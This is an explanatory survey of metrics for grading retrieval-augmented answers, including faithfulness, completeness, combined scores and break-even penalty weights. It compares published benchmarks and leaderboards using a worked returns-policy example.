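The retrieved text contains four relevant facts about returns, and B uses three of them. If the four are equally long, B's completeness is 0.75, compared with 0.6 when measured against the reference answer. The score is higher because the retrieved text doesn't mention free shipping, so B loses no marks for omitting it.

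Friel and colleagues measure length in sentences, so a fact's weight depends on how much space the document gives it. Suppose the shop explains its rule about opened software in three sentences and each of the other rules in one. B then uses three of six relevant sentences, so its completeness falls to 0.5 even though its information has not changed. Completeness also depends on whether a misquoted sentence counts as used. Answer A gives a deadline of 60 days where the text gives 30. An annotator could reasonably count the deadline sentence as used, which would make A fully complete. Otherwise, A scores 0.75.

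The completeness score also depends on GPT-4 judging both which text is relevant and which text the answer used, and it judged relevance less reliably than anything else. On the Jeep questions, its adherence verdicts matched human labels for 93% of answers. Friel and colleagues labelled 40 of those examples themselves to check the other two judgements. GPT-4 agreed with them 94% of the time on which text the answer had used, but only 78% of the time on which text was relevant.

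Friel and colleagues then built 32 systems, varying the retriever, the number of passages, the model and the prompt, and ran each on the same 100 questions. Fetching two passages with a retriever that matches meaning gave the most relevant text. A detailed prompt that told the model to reason step by step reduced hallucinations and raised completeness. They also trained a small model, with 400 million parameters, that graded answers better than large language models working from a few examples. Its small size makes checking every live answer more practical.

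Murugaraj and colleagues define completeness from the question instead. A judge model lists the aspects a full answer should address, using only the question, and completeness is the share of those aspects the answer addresses. A customer who asks how returns work might want to know the deadline, the condition of the goods, when the refund arrives and who pays for shipping. B addresses three of the four. Shipping is on the list even though the retriever found nothing about it, which is an advantage over *RAGBench*.

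The weakness is that the judge can list only questions that someone who hasn't read the retrieved text would think to ask. The exclusion of opened software is unexpected, which is why a customer most needs to hear about it and also why the judge may leave it off the list. Answer A would also get credit for addressing the deadline, even though it gives the wrong one.

Murugaraj and colleagues also use a stricter version of faithfulness in RAGVUE. Names, places and dates must match the retrieved text exactly, and a partly supported claim counts as hallucinated. In one example, a system is asked whether more people today are related to Genghis Khan than to Julius Caesar, and it answers "No", adding that there is no strong supporting evidence. Ragas gives this answer a faithfulness score of 1.0, and RAGVUE gives it 0.0. The lower score seems right, since the conclusion does not follow from the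 passages. Across 100 test answers, many of them deliberately faulty, RAGVUE's score averaged 0.40 and Ragas's averaged 0.52. Murugaraj and colleagues compared the two tools with each other and not with human ratings, so these averages show that RAGVUE is harsher, but not whether it is more accurate.

### RAGChecker's two standards

None of these methods distinguishes the free shipping, which is true, from the voucher, which is invented. Ru and colleagues do so by comparing every claim with both the reference answer and the retrieved text:

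| | Retrieved text supports the claim | Retrieved text does not support it |
|---|---|---|
| **Reference answer supports the claim** | Correct and faithful | Self-knowledge |
| **Reference answer does not support it** | Noise sensitivity | Hallucination |

Hallucination here means a claim that fails both checks. Noise sensitivity covers claims that the generator took from a passage but that do not belong in the answer. Ru and colleagues divide these claims by whether the passage also contained something useful.

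Each score is a share of all the claims in the answer. A claim that the retrieved text does not support must be either self-knowledge or hallucination, so:

Faithfulness + Self-knowledge + Hallucination = 1

A low Ragas score can therefore come from a model that knows a lot or from one that makes things up. The four answers about returns score as follows:

| Answer | Faithfulness | Self-knowledge | Hallucination (RAGChecker) | Adherence (RAGBench) | Completeness, retrieved text | Completeness, reference answer |
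|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: gives 60 days instead of 30 | 3/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | Fails | 0.75 or 1 | 0.8 |
| B: omits two rules | 3/3 | 0 | 0 | Passes | 0.75 | 0.6 |
| C: gives the whole policy and invents a voucher | 4/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | Fails | 1 | 1 |
| D: "I don't know" | Undefined | Undefined | Undefined | No claims to check | 0 | 0 |

RAGChecker counts the voucher as C's hallucination and free shipping as its self-knowledge, but this distinction is only as reliable as the reference answer. If the shop did give vouchers and the reference answer omitted them, RAGChecker would still count the voucher as a hallucination. The method also needs a reference answer for every question, so it loses the main practical advantage of checking against the retrieved text.

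In return, Ru and colleagues can trace omissions to their source. They use two further scores. Claim recall is the share of key points that the retrieved text contains, and it measures the retriever. Context utilisation is the share of those retrieved key points that the answer states, and it measures the generator. An answer's recall against the reference follows from the two:

Recall = Claim recall × Context utilisation + Share of key points stated from memory

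For B, this gives 0.8 × 0.75 + 0 = 0.6, because the retriever missed one fact and the generator left out another. For A, it gives 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 = 0.8, because A gets the deadline wrong but adds free shipping from memory. Context utilisation counts facts, so unlike completeness in *RAGBench*, it doesn't change when a document explains one rule at greater length.

### Faithful answers from bad or missing sources

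An answer can be fully faithful to the retrieved text and still mislead the customer. Suppose the retriever had fetched last year's returns policy, which allowed 60 days, instead of the current one. The text would then support A's deadline, and A's faithfulness would rise from 3/5 to 4/5. RAGChecker would classify the error as noise sensitivity instead of hallucination. A customer who posted a parcel on day 45 would still get no refund, and a grader with the reference answer would still find a contradiction.

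Completeness has the same problem. If the retriever had found only the rule about original packaging, an answer that repeated it would score 100% for both faithfulness and completeness in *RAGBench*, even though it covered only one key point in five. A score against the retrieved text can even reward a system for relying on that text uncritically. When Ru and colleagues tested eight systems, they found that the faithful open-source models tended to do this.

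Defenders of faithfulness reply that this separation is useful because the system's maintainers need to know which part to repair. If the generator had been given the correct page and still wrote 60 days, the maintainers should change the model or its instructions. If it copied the figure from last year's page, a better model would make the same mistake, and they should remove the page. A grader who only compares the answer with the reference records the same contradiction in both cases.

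There is some evidence that the retriever deserves this attention. *Beyond Relevance* compared 15 ways of retrieving text and found that when the retrieved documents covered more key points, the answers usually did too. The link was weaker for systems that search several times before answering.

The reply is a good argument about diagnosis, but it depends on someone also checking the retriever. Claim recall requires a reference answer. Murugaraj and colleagues instead measure the share of the question's aspects for which at least one passage has evidence, but this measure has the same weakness as their list of aspects. With either score, a grader would still need a current policy for comparison to detect that a retrieved one is out of date. An evaluator who reports only faithfulness has tested the generator but learned little about what customers were wrongly told or which passages they never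 saw.

### Coverage and support in the TREC RAG track

Since the TREC RAG track began in 2024, its organisers have scored coverage and support separately. They check coverage against a list of key points and support against the passages that an answer cites. The first year's coverage report, *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2024), does not address hallucinations and leaves support to a separate report.

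Upadhyay and colleagues report that in 2025 assessors scored support by comparing each sentence with the first passage it cited. They gave 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. Weighted precision averages these scores over all citations, and weighted recall averages them over all sentences. In their example, one passage partly supports the first of an answer's three sentences, another fully supports the second, and the third sentence cites nothing. Precision is (0.5 + 1) / 2 = 0.75, and recall is (0.5 + 1) / 3 = 0.5.

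This measure is narrower than faithfulness in Ragas, because a sentence gets no credit if it cites the wrong passage, even when another retrieved passage supports it. The scale also has no grade for contradiction, so a sentence that contradicts its source scores the same as one with an irrelevant citation.

Upadhyay and colleagues report results for systems that had to answer complex requests, each several sentences long, in at most 400 words. The table shows six of the runs that assessors graded by hand on both measures, where a run is one system's set of answers. The assessors grouped the key points by sub-topic and counted a sub-topic as covered if the answer fully stated at least one of its key points.

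| Run | Vital key points covered | Sub-topics covered | Support precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kun-Third | 0.39 | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| LAS-agentic-RAG-agent | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.37 |
| IDACCS-nugg-gpt-4-1 | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| genSubQ_merge | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| IDACCS-hybrid-gpt4-1 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.79 |
| no-llm-refined | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.84 |

Among the hand-graded runs, Kun-Third had the highest coverage and no-llm-refined had the highest support. Someone choosing by support alone would have picked no-llm-refined, which left out 94% of the vital key points. The coverage scores come from 22 requests and the support scores from 17, so small differences between runs mean little, but a gap this wide is unlikely to be due to chance.

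Low support does not prove that an answer is false. genSubQ_merge covered half of the sub-topics, more than IDACCS-hybrid-gpt4-1, but the passages it cited gave its statements almost no support. The statements may be true but cited to the wrong passages.

The 2026 track set 119 requests and raised the limit to 1,024 words. *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (Zendel, Ran and colleagues, 2026) reports the official coverage results, which depended heavily on how the key points were produced. On 17 requests with criteria written by people, the best run covered 89% of the vital points and the median run 72%. On 25 other requests, with key points that assessors drew from documents, the best run covered 73% and the median run 49%. When software generated the key points for the same 25 requests, the best run still covered 67%, but the median fell to 16%.

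In *DM-Lab at TREC 2026 RAG*, Irankhah, Ramachandran and colleagues (2026) explain that the 2026 rules reward citation support as well as coverage and overall quality. Neither team's report includes an official support score, so the 2025 results are still the latest to show both measures together.

Irankhah and colleagues' own tests show a weakness in support precision, which can rise when bad citations are deleted even though just as many unsupported statements remain. They had a model check every citation and delete those that did not support their sentence. They measured a rise in precision from 0.725 to 0.926, while recall stayed at 0.731. In the earlier example, if the third sentence had cited an irrelevant passage, precision would have been (0.5 + 1 + 0) / 3 = 0.5. Deleting that citation would raise precision to 0.75 but leave recall at 0.5, because the unsupported sentence would still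 be there. In the answers that Irankhah and colleagues submitted, 24% of the sentences and other units had no citation.

Zendel and colleagues describe a more drastic failure, in which one of their systems wrote a 922-word report on the rules for using AI in hiring. During the final review, the model was told to add a citation to the opening sentence and keep the rest. It returned only the corrected sentence, 21 words long, and the software accepted this as the finished report. The report's coverage was zero and it lost all eight side-by-side comparisons, but its support would have been perfect if the new citation was sound.

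Assessors do not always prefer the answer with the highest coverage. In the first batch of 17 requests, they preferred the team's owa-glm5 system to its sol-research-first system on 13, although owa-glm5 covered slightly fewer vital points (85% against 89%). It also wrote shorter reports in simpler sentences, but Zendel and colleagues could not establish that this was the reason. In the second batch, assessors preferred sol-research-first, by a margin that could be due to chance. Citations seem to have little influence on such comparisons. In the team's tests, separate citation checks found weaknesses that had not shown up in the side-by-side judgements.

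### Incomplete answers labelled as hallucinations

The track's organisers distinguish missing content from unsupported content, but Pandit and colleagues count missing content as a form of hallucination. They generated 10,000 false answers to medical questions and sorted them into four types of hallucination. One type is "Incomplete Information", an answer that stays on topic but omits essential details. Their example is answering "Penicillin kills bacteria" when asked how penicillin treats strep throat.

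That answer is true, and any passage about penicillin would support it. Es and colleagues' method would give it a faithfulness score of 1, Zhu and colleagues would record an omission, and Pandit and colleagues count it as a hallucination.

Their largest category, misinterpretation of the question, makes up 76% of the dataset and has a similar example. When asked whether high doses of vitamin C improve survival in sepsis, the system replies that vitamin C is water-soluble and plays a role in the immune system. The reply is true but does not answer the question. The other two types, wrong biological mechanisms and fabricated evidence, are closer to what most people mean by hallucination. Fabricated evidence accounts for only 0.5% of the answers.

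Four parts of the returns answers illustrate how far the definitions differ. The table gives the verdict under each one on whether the item is a hallucination:

| Item | Contradicts a key point | Unsupported by retrieved text | RAGChecker | MedHallu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 60-day deadline in A | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Free shipping in A and C | No | Yes | No | No |
| The voucher in C | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
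| The missing software rule in B | No | No | No | Yes |

No two columns are the same, so a 5% hallucination rate means little unless the company reporting it also states which definition it used.

The label also affects how researchers interpret their results. When Pandit and colleagues used a small model, Qwen2-7B, as a detector, it caught 76.6% of the fabricated evidence but only 54% of the incomplete answers. They conclude that partial information is harder to detect than outright fabrication. That may be true, but some of the apparent misses could come from a different definition of hallucination. A detector that counts only false statements as hallucinations would be right to pass the answer about penicillin. The comparison is also shaky because fabricated evidence makes up only about 50 of the 10,000 answers.

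### Faithfulness leaderboards

The best-known public rankings use the retrieved-text definition. Vectara, which sells software for retrieval-augmented systems, has published hallucination rates for language models since 2023. Its original leaderboard relies on HHEM, a detection model that Vectara built for the purpose. Because such detectors have limits, *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) adds a second leaderboard that uses FaithJudge, a judge model given examples of hallucinations that people have marked. This leaderboard covers summaries, answers to questions and text written from structured data. Models frequently added unsupported claims or contradicted the text even when they were given relevant passages.

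Vectara has also launched a larger and harder version of its leaderboard to challenge models such as GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4. Newer models have overtaken all of these during 2026, so the launch rankings are a poor guide to which current model is the most faithful. A model's rates on the old and new leaderboards are not comparable, because the two leaderboards use different documents.

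Both kinds of leaderboard supply the source text, so they test the generator but not the retriever. A hallucination rate also doesn't account for length or omissions, so a model that summarised a ten-page contract in one accurate sentence would have a rate of zero.

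## The case for one combined score

A system can improve its hallucination rate by saying less, or its completeness by saying everything. For example, a returns chatbot would omit nothing if it answered every question with the shop's entire terms and conditions. People tend to exploit whichever number decides the outcome, so defenders of a combined score want one that falls when an answer is either wrong or empty.

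Two separate scores may also leave no clear winner. In K-QA, the most complete system was not the one with the fewest contradictions. *SIGIR 2025 – LiveRAG Challenge Report* (Carmel, Filice and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that had to choose a first, second and third place, with prizes of $5,000, $3,000 and $2,000. A company faces the same problem when a new version of its chatbot covers four more key points in a hundred but contradicts one more. It has to weigh one change against the other before releasing the version, and a formula chosen in advance at least treats every version alike.

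An evaluator can rank by a combined score and still report its parts beside it. People lose information when they quote only the total. How much they lose depends on whether the evaluator built the score by labelling whole answers, scoring each key point, making one check a condition of another, or asking for a single grade.

### One signed label per answer

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *CRAG*, gave every answer one of four labels, each with a score:

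| Label | Score | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1 | Correct, with no hallucinated content |
| Acceptable | 0.5 | Useful, with minor errors that do not spoil its usefulness |
| Missing | 0 | "I don't know", a request for clarification, or a system error |
| Incorrect | −1 | Wrong or irrelevant |

They call the average of these scores truthfulness. A wrong answer scores less than no answer because it damages the user's trust more, though the right size of that penalty is disputed. The benchmark has 4,409 questions about finance, sport, music, films and general knowledge. Many have short answers, such as the number of Oscars Meryl Streep has won. The benchmark was the basis of the 2024 KDD Cup, a contest that drew thousands of participants and submissions.

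The results for GPT-4 Turbo are a good argument for this kind of score. Without retrieval, it answered 33.5% of the questions correctly and 13.5% incorrectly. With web pages and a database to draw on, it answered 43.6% correctly but 30.1% incorrectly, and its truthfulness fell from 20.0% to 13.4%. Yang and colleagues blame irrelevant search results for the extra errors. With the same sources, Llama 3 70B's correct answers rose by 8.3 points and its incorrect ones by only 2.7, so its truthfulness increased from 3.4% to 9.1%. Accuracy alone would have shown a similar gain for both models.

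They also had people grade five commercial systems of the time. The figures are percentages:

| System | Perfect | Acceptable | Missing | Incorrect | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot Pro | 62.6 | 11.7 | 7.8 | 17.9 | 50.6 |
| Gemini Advanced | 60.8 | 10.1 | 12.5 | 16.6 | 49.3 |
| ChatGPT Plus | 59.8 | 13.3 | 1.9 | 25.0 | 41.5 |
| Meta SG | 52.5 | 9.7 | 21.8 | 16.0 | 41.4 |
| Perplexity.ai | 55.8 | 8.8 | 10.1 | 25.3 | 34.9 |

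These products have changed a great deal since 2024, but the near-tie between ChatGPT Plus and Meta SG, which scored 41.5 and 41.4, is still a useful example. ChatGPT Plus answered almost every question and was wrong a quarter of the time. Meta SG left more than a fifth of the questions unanswered and was wrong on 16%. A bank and a quiz app would probably choose differently between them, but neither could make that choice from the scores alone.

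The tie also depends on details of the scoring. When Yang and colleagues weighted the question types by how often real users ask them, Meta SG led 50.5 to 41.8. Their automatic graders, unlike the human ones, give an acceptable answer the full 1 point. Applying that rule to the human labels would put ChatGPT Plus ahead, 48.1 to 46.2.

One label per answer works reasonably well for a question with one short answer, but a returns policy has several parts. A grader would probably label answer A incorrect, since a wrong deadline spoils its usefulness. A would then score −1, below D's "I don't know", despite its four correct rules. A grader could call B perfect despite its two omissions, because B contains no errors and the "missing" label covers only replies that give no answer. C cannot be perfect because it contains an invention. It scores 0.5 if the grader considers the voucher a minor error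 and −1 otherwise.

*CRAG-MM* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the successor to this benchmark, contains questions about images, most of them taken with smart glasses. It drops the "acceptable" label, leaving only scores of 1, 0 and −1. Graders no longer have to judge which errors are minor, but they now have to call a nearly perfect answer either perfect or incorrect.

The simpler scale can still produce a tie. GPT-5 answered 63% of the single questions correctly and 31% incorrectly, for a truthfulness of 32%. The best of the straightforward retrieval systems that Wang and colleagues built also reached 32%, although none of those systems answered more than 50% correctly. Truthfulness on this scale is accuracy minus the share of wrong answers, so that system answered at most 18% of the questions incorrectly.

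They also added about 2,000 conversations of two to six turns. If a system gives two wrong or missing answers in a row, the conversation ends and the remaining turns count as missing, on the assumption that a real user would have given up. Suppose a system's five answers would be right, wrong, "I don't know", right and right. The conversation ends after the third turn and scores 0, whereas the average of all five answers would have been 0.4. But the rule also limits how low a bad system can score. Five wrong answers would average −1, while stopping after two gives −0.4.

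*A Curriculum Learning Approach to Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which used the dataset, describes a slightly different rule, in which a conversation ends only after two incorrect answers in a row. Under this rule, the conversation in the example would continue and score 0.4. The difference matters most for cautious systems, which could say "I don't know" twice without losing the remaining turns. Under either rule, a conversation's average score does not show whether the system made mistakes throughout or failed early and never reached the later turns.

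### One signed score per key point

LiveRAG applied plus and minus signs to single facts. On the day of the contest, 25 teams had two hours to answer 500 questions they had not seen before. They all searched the same 15 million web documents and had to use the same model, Falcon3-10B-Instruct, to write the answers, so the contest mainly compared their retrieval and prompts. Carmel and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge model and computed a score called correctness in these steps:

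1. The judge splits the reference answer into key points and classifies each as direct, useful or useless.
2. Each direct or useful key point scores 1 if the answer entails it, 0 if the answer is neutral and −1 if the answer contradicts it.
3. Coverage is 0.7 times the average score of the direct points plus 0.3 times the average score of the useful ones. If there are no useful points, it is simply the average of the direct ones.
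4. The judge splits the system's answer into claims and classifies them in the same way. Relatedness is the number of direct claims divided by the number of direct and useless claims together.
5. Correctness is the harmonic mean of the two:

Correctness = 2 × Coverage × Relatedness / (Coverage + Relatedness)

A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two parts, so it penalizes padding heavily. If the chatbot pastes in terms and conditions with five direct claims and 45 useless ones, its coverage is 1 and its relatedness is 0.1. An ordinary average would be 0.55, but the harmonic mean is only 0.18. The contest also discouraged long answers by grading only the first 300 words.

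The four answers about returns score as follows if the judge classifies all five key points as direct and the voucher as useless:

| Answer | Coverage | Relatedness | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: gives 60 days instead of 30 | (4 − 1) / 5 = 0.6 | 5/5 = 1 | 0.75 |
| B: omits two rules | 3/5 = 0.6 | 3/3 = 1 | 0.75 |
| C: gives the whole policy and invents a voucher | 5/5 = 1 | 5/6 = 0.83 | 0.91 |
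| D: "I don't know" | 0 | Undefined | Undefined |

A and B both score 0.75, although only A misinforms the customer and the shop's lawyer would much prefer B. A loses two points because its contradicted key point scores −1 instead of 1, and B loses two points by omitting two rules. Coverage doesn't distinguish them either, so publishing both parts of the score wouldn't show the difference. Only the counts of entailed, neutral and contradicted key points would show it.

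C scores highest and loses just 0.09 for its invented claim, and that penalty is for irrelevance rather than falsehood. *RAGtifier* (Cofala, Xion and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a grading prompt, based on the contest's guidelines, that assesses relevance "regardless its factual correctness". C's invented promise of a voucher for returning goods is arguably relevant to how returns work. If the judge classified it as direct or useful, C's relatedness would be 1 and its score perfect.

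The weights can break the tie between A and B. If the judge classifies the deadline and the software rule as direct and the other three points as useful, A's coverage is 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.3. The first term is zero because A's error on the deadline cancels out its correct software rule. B's coverage is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.67 = 0.55. The harmonic means are 0.46 for A and 0.71 for B, so B ranks higher. But the same weights can make an omission lower coverage more than a false statement does. An otherwise complete answer loses 0.2 in coverage if it gives the wrong time for the refund, a useful point, and 0.35 if it leaves out the software rule, a direct point.

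The formula fails for very bad answers. An answer that states one key point correctly and contradicts the other four has a coverage of −0.6. With a relatedness of 1, its harmonic mean would be −3, far outside any sensible range. If it contradicted all five, the formula would divide by zero. Carmel and colleagues do not explain how they handled negative coverage.

The organisers say in a footnote that they rescaled correctness to run from −1 to 2, following CRAG, but they give no formula, and the published CRAG scale stops at 1. The prompt in *RAGtifier* may indicate how they did it. It gives 2 for an answer that is correct and relevant, 1 for a correct answer with irrelevant content, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an incorrect answer. Doubling the positive scores would fit this scale, and the contest's highest score, 1.23, would then correspond to a harmonic mean of 0.62. If the organisers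 instead stretched the whole −1 to 1 range, it would correspond to 0.49.

LiveRAG reported faithfulness separately, using a version of the Ragas score that runs from −1 to 1. Two groups of teams competed in separate sessions, with mostly different questions. The table shows some of the results:

| Team | Session | Rank in session | Correctness (−1 to 2) | Faithfulness (−1 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
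| Magikarp | 2 | 1 | 1.23 | 0.66 |
| RMIT-ADMS | 1 | 1 | 1.20 | 0.48 |
| Ped100X | 1 | 3 | 0.93 | 0.04 |
| PRMAS-DRCA | 1 | 4 | 0.92 | 0.41 |
| BagBag | 1 | 6 | 0.69 | −0.91 |
| UniClustRAG | 1 | 7 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| AugmentRAG-TUD | 2 | 13 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Gravitational Lens | 1 | 12 | 0.38 | −0.99 |

Carmel and colleagues write that correctness and faithfulness both contributed to the final evaluation, but these rankings follow correctness alone. Ped100X finished just ahead of PRMAS-DRCA, although its passages supported its answers far less. BagBag and UniClustRAG had almost the same correctness but very different faithfulness scores. In the second session, the last-placed team matched the winner's faithfulness. The organisers then reviewed the leading entries by hand.

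BagBag drastically shortened and summarised its passages before giving them to the model, which probably explains its result. Still, a faithfulness of −0.91 is oddly low. Under the published formula, each claim takes the score of the passage that supports it best, so a claim gets −1 only if every passage contradicts it. This seems unlikely to have happened to nearly every claim in BagBag's answers. The judge may have followed the prompt in *RAGtifier* instead, which uses −1 for an answer with no support at all. The score would then mean that the answers lacked support, whether or not they contradicted anything.

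Cofala and colleagues, whose own system came third in the second session, used the LiveRAG prompt to grade answers to 100 questions. Answers written without any documents scored almost as high on correctness as the best retrieval set-ups, but had the lowest faithfulness of all. The separate faithfulness column is useful because a company that looked only at correctness might not notice that its system had stopped using the documents.

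Their experience also shows that a release decision can depend on how the system is graded. Before the official results, they graded their own entry without access to the reference answers and measured a correctness of 1.91. The organisers' judge gave it 1.13. A company that required at least 1.5 would have released the system based on the first score but not the second.

### A gate before the score

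Some evaluators avoid trading hallucination against incompleteness by requiring an answer to pass one check before it reaches the next. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025) tests long answers that a model writes from a document in the prompt. Judge models first reject answers that don't address the user's request, then check whether the document supports the rest. A model therefore can't score well by replying to every request with one safe sentence. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that the original benchmark had 1,719 examples, with up to 32,000 tokens of input, and a panel of three judge models. An early leader, Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 83.6%.

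A gate like this only sets a minimum. Answer B would pass both checks because it addresses the customer's question and the retrieved text supports everything in it. Adding the missing software rule would not raise its score. A reader also cannot tell from the final percentage whether the failed answers were evasive or unsupported, or how much the passing ones left out.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) introduced a second version of the benchmark with better judge models. Gemini 2.5 Pro led it with 74.2%, well below the older Gemini 2.0 Flash's score on the first version. The lower score is more likely due to the change of judges than to a decline in the models. A company with a threshold based on the old version would have to set a new one.

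The second version is one of four tests that Cheng and colleagues average into a single FACTS score. The others cover questions about images, questions answered from memory and those answered with a search tool. The average can mislead someone who needs only one of these abilities. OpenAI's o3 averaged 52.0 and Claude 4.5 Opus 51.3, so they look about equally factual. On grounding, which matters most for a system that answers from documents, o3 scored 36.2 and Claude 62.1. Gemini 3 Pro, which had the highest average, came fourth on grounding.

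The image test counts an answer as accurate only if it passes checks for both completeness and hallucination. For each question, people listed the essential facts and some non-essential ones. A judge model decides whether the answer covers the essential facts, and whether it contradicts any listed fact, the image or common knowledge. One answer in the paper covered all four essential facts about a painted mural but scored zero because it gave the wrong colour and position for the artist's signature. Another scored zero because it gave the wrong genus for a butterfly, which was all the question asked for.

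Cheng and colleagues publish the pass rate for each check beside the combined accuracy, and these three numbers are enough to work out how the failures overlap. If 65.1% of a model's answers contain no contradiction and 41.5% pass both checks, then 23.6% are free of contradictions but incomplete. The table gives the full breakdown for five models, in per cent:

| Model | Passes both checks | Incomplete only | Contradictory only | Fails both checks |
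|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.9 | 11.9 | 20.8 | 20.4 |
| GPT-5 | 44.1 | 20.6 | 15.8 | 19.5 |
| GPT-5 mini | 41.5 | 23.6 | 17.3 | 17.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 41.0 | 12.9 | 23.8 | 22.3 |
| Grok 4 | 25.7 | 6.3 | 32.1 | 35.9 |

GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash are level on accuracy, but they fail in different ways. About 35% of GPT-5 mini's answers contained a contradiction, against 46% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's. Newer models have since replaced all five models, but the same breakdown is possible for any benchmark that publishes the two pass rates rather than only the accuracy figure.

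A gate also needs a threshold for completeness. When Cheng and colleagues compared the judge with human graders, they counted an answer as complete if it covered at least half of the essential facts. If all five rules of the returns policy are essential, B covers 60% of them, so it passes at that threshold but fails if the judge requires every fact. A fails either way, and C passes either way unless the judge calls the voucher a contradiction.

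### A single grade or a weighted mean

The simplest way to get one number is to ask a judge model for a grade. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way for Assessing Document Retrieval-Augmented Generation?*, had GPT-4o compare each answer with the reference answer and grade it from 1 to 10. They counted grades of 7 or more as correct, 3 or less as incorrect and the rest as partially correct. This method takes little work and is flexible, since the judge can weigh each fact by its importance without anybody listing key points or choosing weights.

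The drawback is that the middle grades cover several different faults. An answer gets 4 to 6 if it is partially correct but "misses important information", is somewhat vague or contains minor inaccuracies. Answer B belongs there because of its omissions. Answer A could too if the judge regards the wrong deadline as minor, so both might get a 5. This band can also contain most of the answers. When GPT-4o answered the single-step questions without any documents, 74.8% of its answers were partially correct. Readers can't tell from that figure whether those answers were mostly vague, mostly incomplete or often slightly wrong.

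The rubric has no grade for an abstention either. Of the complete systems that Shen and colleagues compared, M3DocRAG looked the worst, with 42.8% of its answers incorrect, and MDocAgent looked the best, with 22.9%. But a separate analysis of the responses found that M3DocRAG usually recognised when it had failed to find the right pages and declined to answer. MDocAgent tried to answer nearly everything, and often speculated or made things up when it had not found the pages. Shen and colleagues conclude that developers have emphasised answering too much over admitting ignorance. They could not have reached that conclusion from the grades, because a refusal and an invented answer can both end up in the lowest band.

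Merging the two failures does less harm when both lead to the same decision. In *RARE*, Zeng, Cao and colleagues (2025) used a scale from 1 to 5 to check the questions and reference answers that a language model had written for their benchmark. A 2 for correctness means that a major fact is "missing/misstated/unsupported", and a 1 means that the answer contradicts or ignores the source. They kept only items that scored above 3 on every criterion. A reference answer with a missing fact and one with a false fact are both unfit for use, so they didn't need to tell the two apart, though someone repairing the rejected items would.

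They graded the systems' answers differently, counting an answer as correct if it matched the reference answer, if one text contained the other, or if a model of word meaning rated the two as more than 90% similar. This rule also doesn't score errors and omissions separately. An answer that contained the whole reference answer would pass even if it ended with an invented voucher.

An evaluator can also measure several qualities separately and combine them with a formula. Cherif (2026), in *HalluScan*, proposes a weighted geometric mean, which multiplies its parts so that a low value in one pulls down the total:

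HalluScore = (1 − *e*)^0.4 × *s*^0.3 × (1 − *f*)^0.3

Here *e* is the share of claims that contradict verified facts, *s* measures how similar the answer's sentences are to one another in meaning, and *f* is the share of claims that no available source supports. Suppose all the returns answers have a coherence *s* of 1. Answer A has one contradiction and two unsupported claims out of five, so it scores 0.8^0.4 × 0.6^0.3 = 0.78. The wrong deadline counts twice, as a contradiction and as an unsupported claim. Answer C has two unsupported claims out of six and scores 0.89.

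B scores a perfect 1 because the formula has no term for completeness. An answer that mentioned only the original packaging would also score 1. HalluScore combines several measures of hallucination and coherence, but a system can still raise its score by saying less, which is the problem a combined score is supposed to solve. A reader who sees only the total also cannot tell an answer with a few false claims from one that is accurate but jumps between subjects.

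The evidence that HalluScore measures quality is weak. Cherif tested it on answers from four small models, with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, and measured quality by automatically matching those answers with the correct ones. On the 30% of answers set aside for testing, the correlation between HalluScore and quality was 0.103, so HalluScore accounted for about 1% of the variation in quality. Cherif got even that result only after reversing some of the component scores, which had turned out to be higher for correct answers than for hallucinated ones. Without the reversal, the correlation was −0.208, so better answers tended to get lower scores.

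The positive correlation of 0.103 could easily be due to chance. Cherif describes it as statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.04, but a correlation of that size in a sample of 180 answers (30% of the 600) normally has a p-value of about 0.17.

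## How many omissions one false statement should outweigh

Any score that combines errors and omissions implies that one is worse than the other by some amount, even if its designers never discuss the amount. In CRAG and LiveRAG, one wrong answer or contradicted key point cancels one correct one. The choice is easier to see in a simpler formula, which subtracts hallucination from completeness using a penalty weight *w*:

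Score = Completeness − *w* × Hallucination

The weight *w* is the number of correct key points that one contradicted key point cancels. Answer A gives the wrong return window and scores 0.8 − 0.2*w*. Answer B omits two rules but contradicts nothing, so it scores 0.6 at any weight. The two tie at *w* = 1, and B scores higher above that. Answer D, "I don't know", scores 0 at any weight, so it beats A once *w* exceeds 4.

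A contradicted key point also lowers completeness, because the answer has failed to state it correctly. A contradiction therefore counts as 1 + *w* lost key points, while an omission counts as one. The two are equally bad at *w* = 0, but at *w* = 1 a contradiction is as bad as two omissions, which is why A ties with B.

### Finding the break-even weight

Someone choosing between two systems doesn't need an exact weight. They can work out the weight at which the systems tie and decide whether their own is higher or lower:

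Break-even *w* = difference in completeness / difference in hallucination

In RAGEval's English results, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 4.8 points higher than Llama3-8B on completeness but also had 0.6 points more hallucination. Llama3-8B is the better choice of the two only if *w*, the weight of a point of hallucination relative to a point of completeness, is above 8. GPT-4o had the best result on both measures, so it ranks first at any weight.

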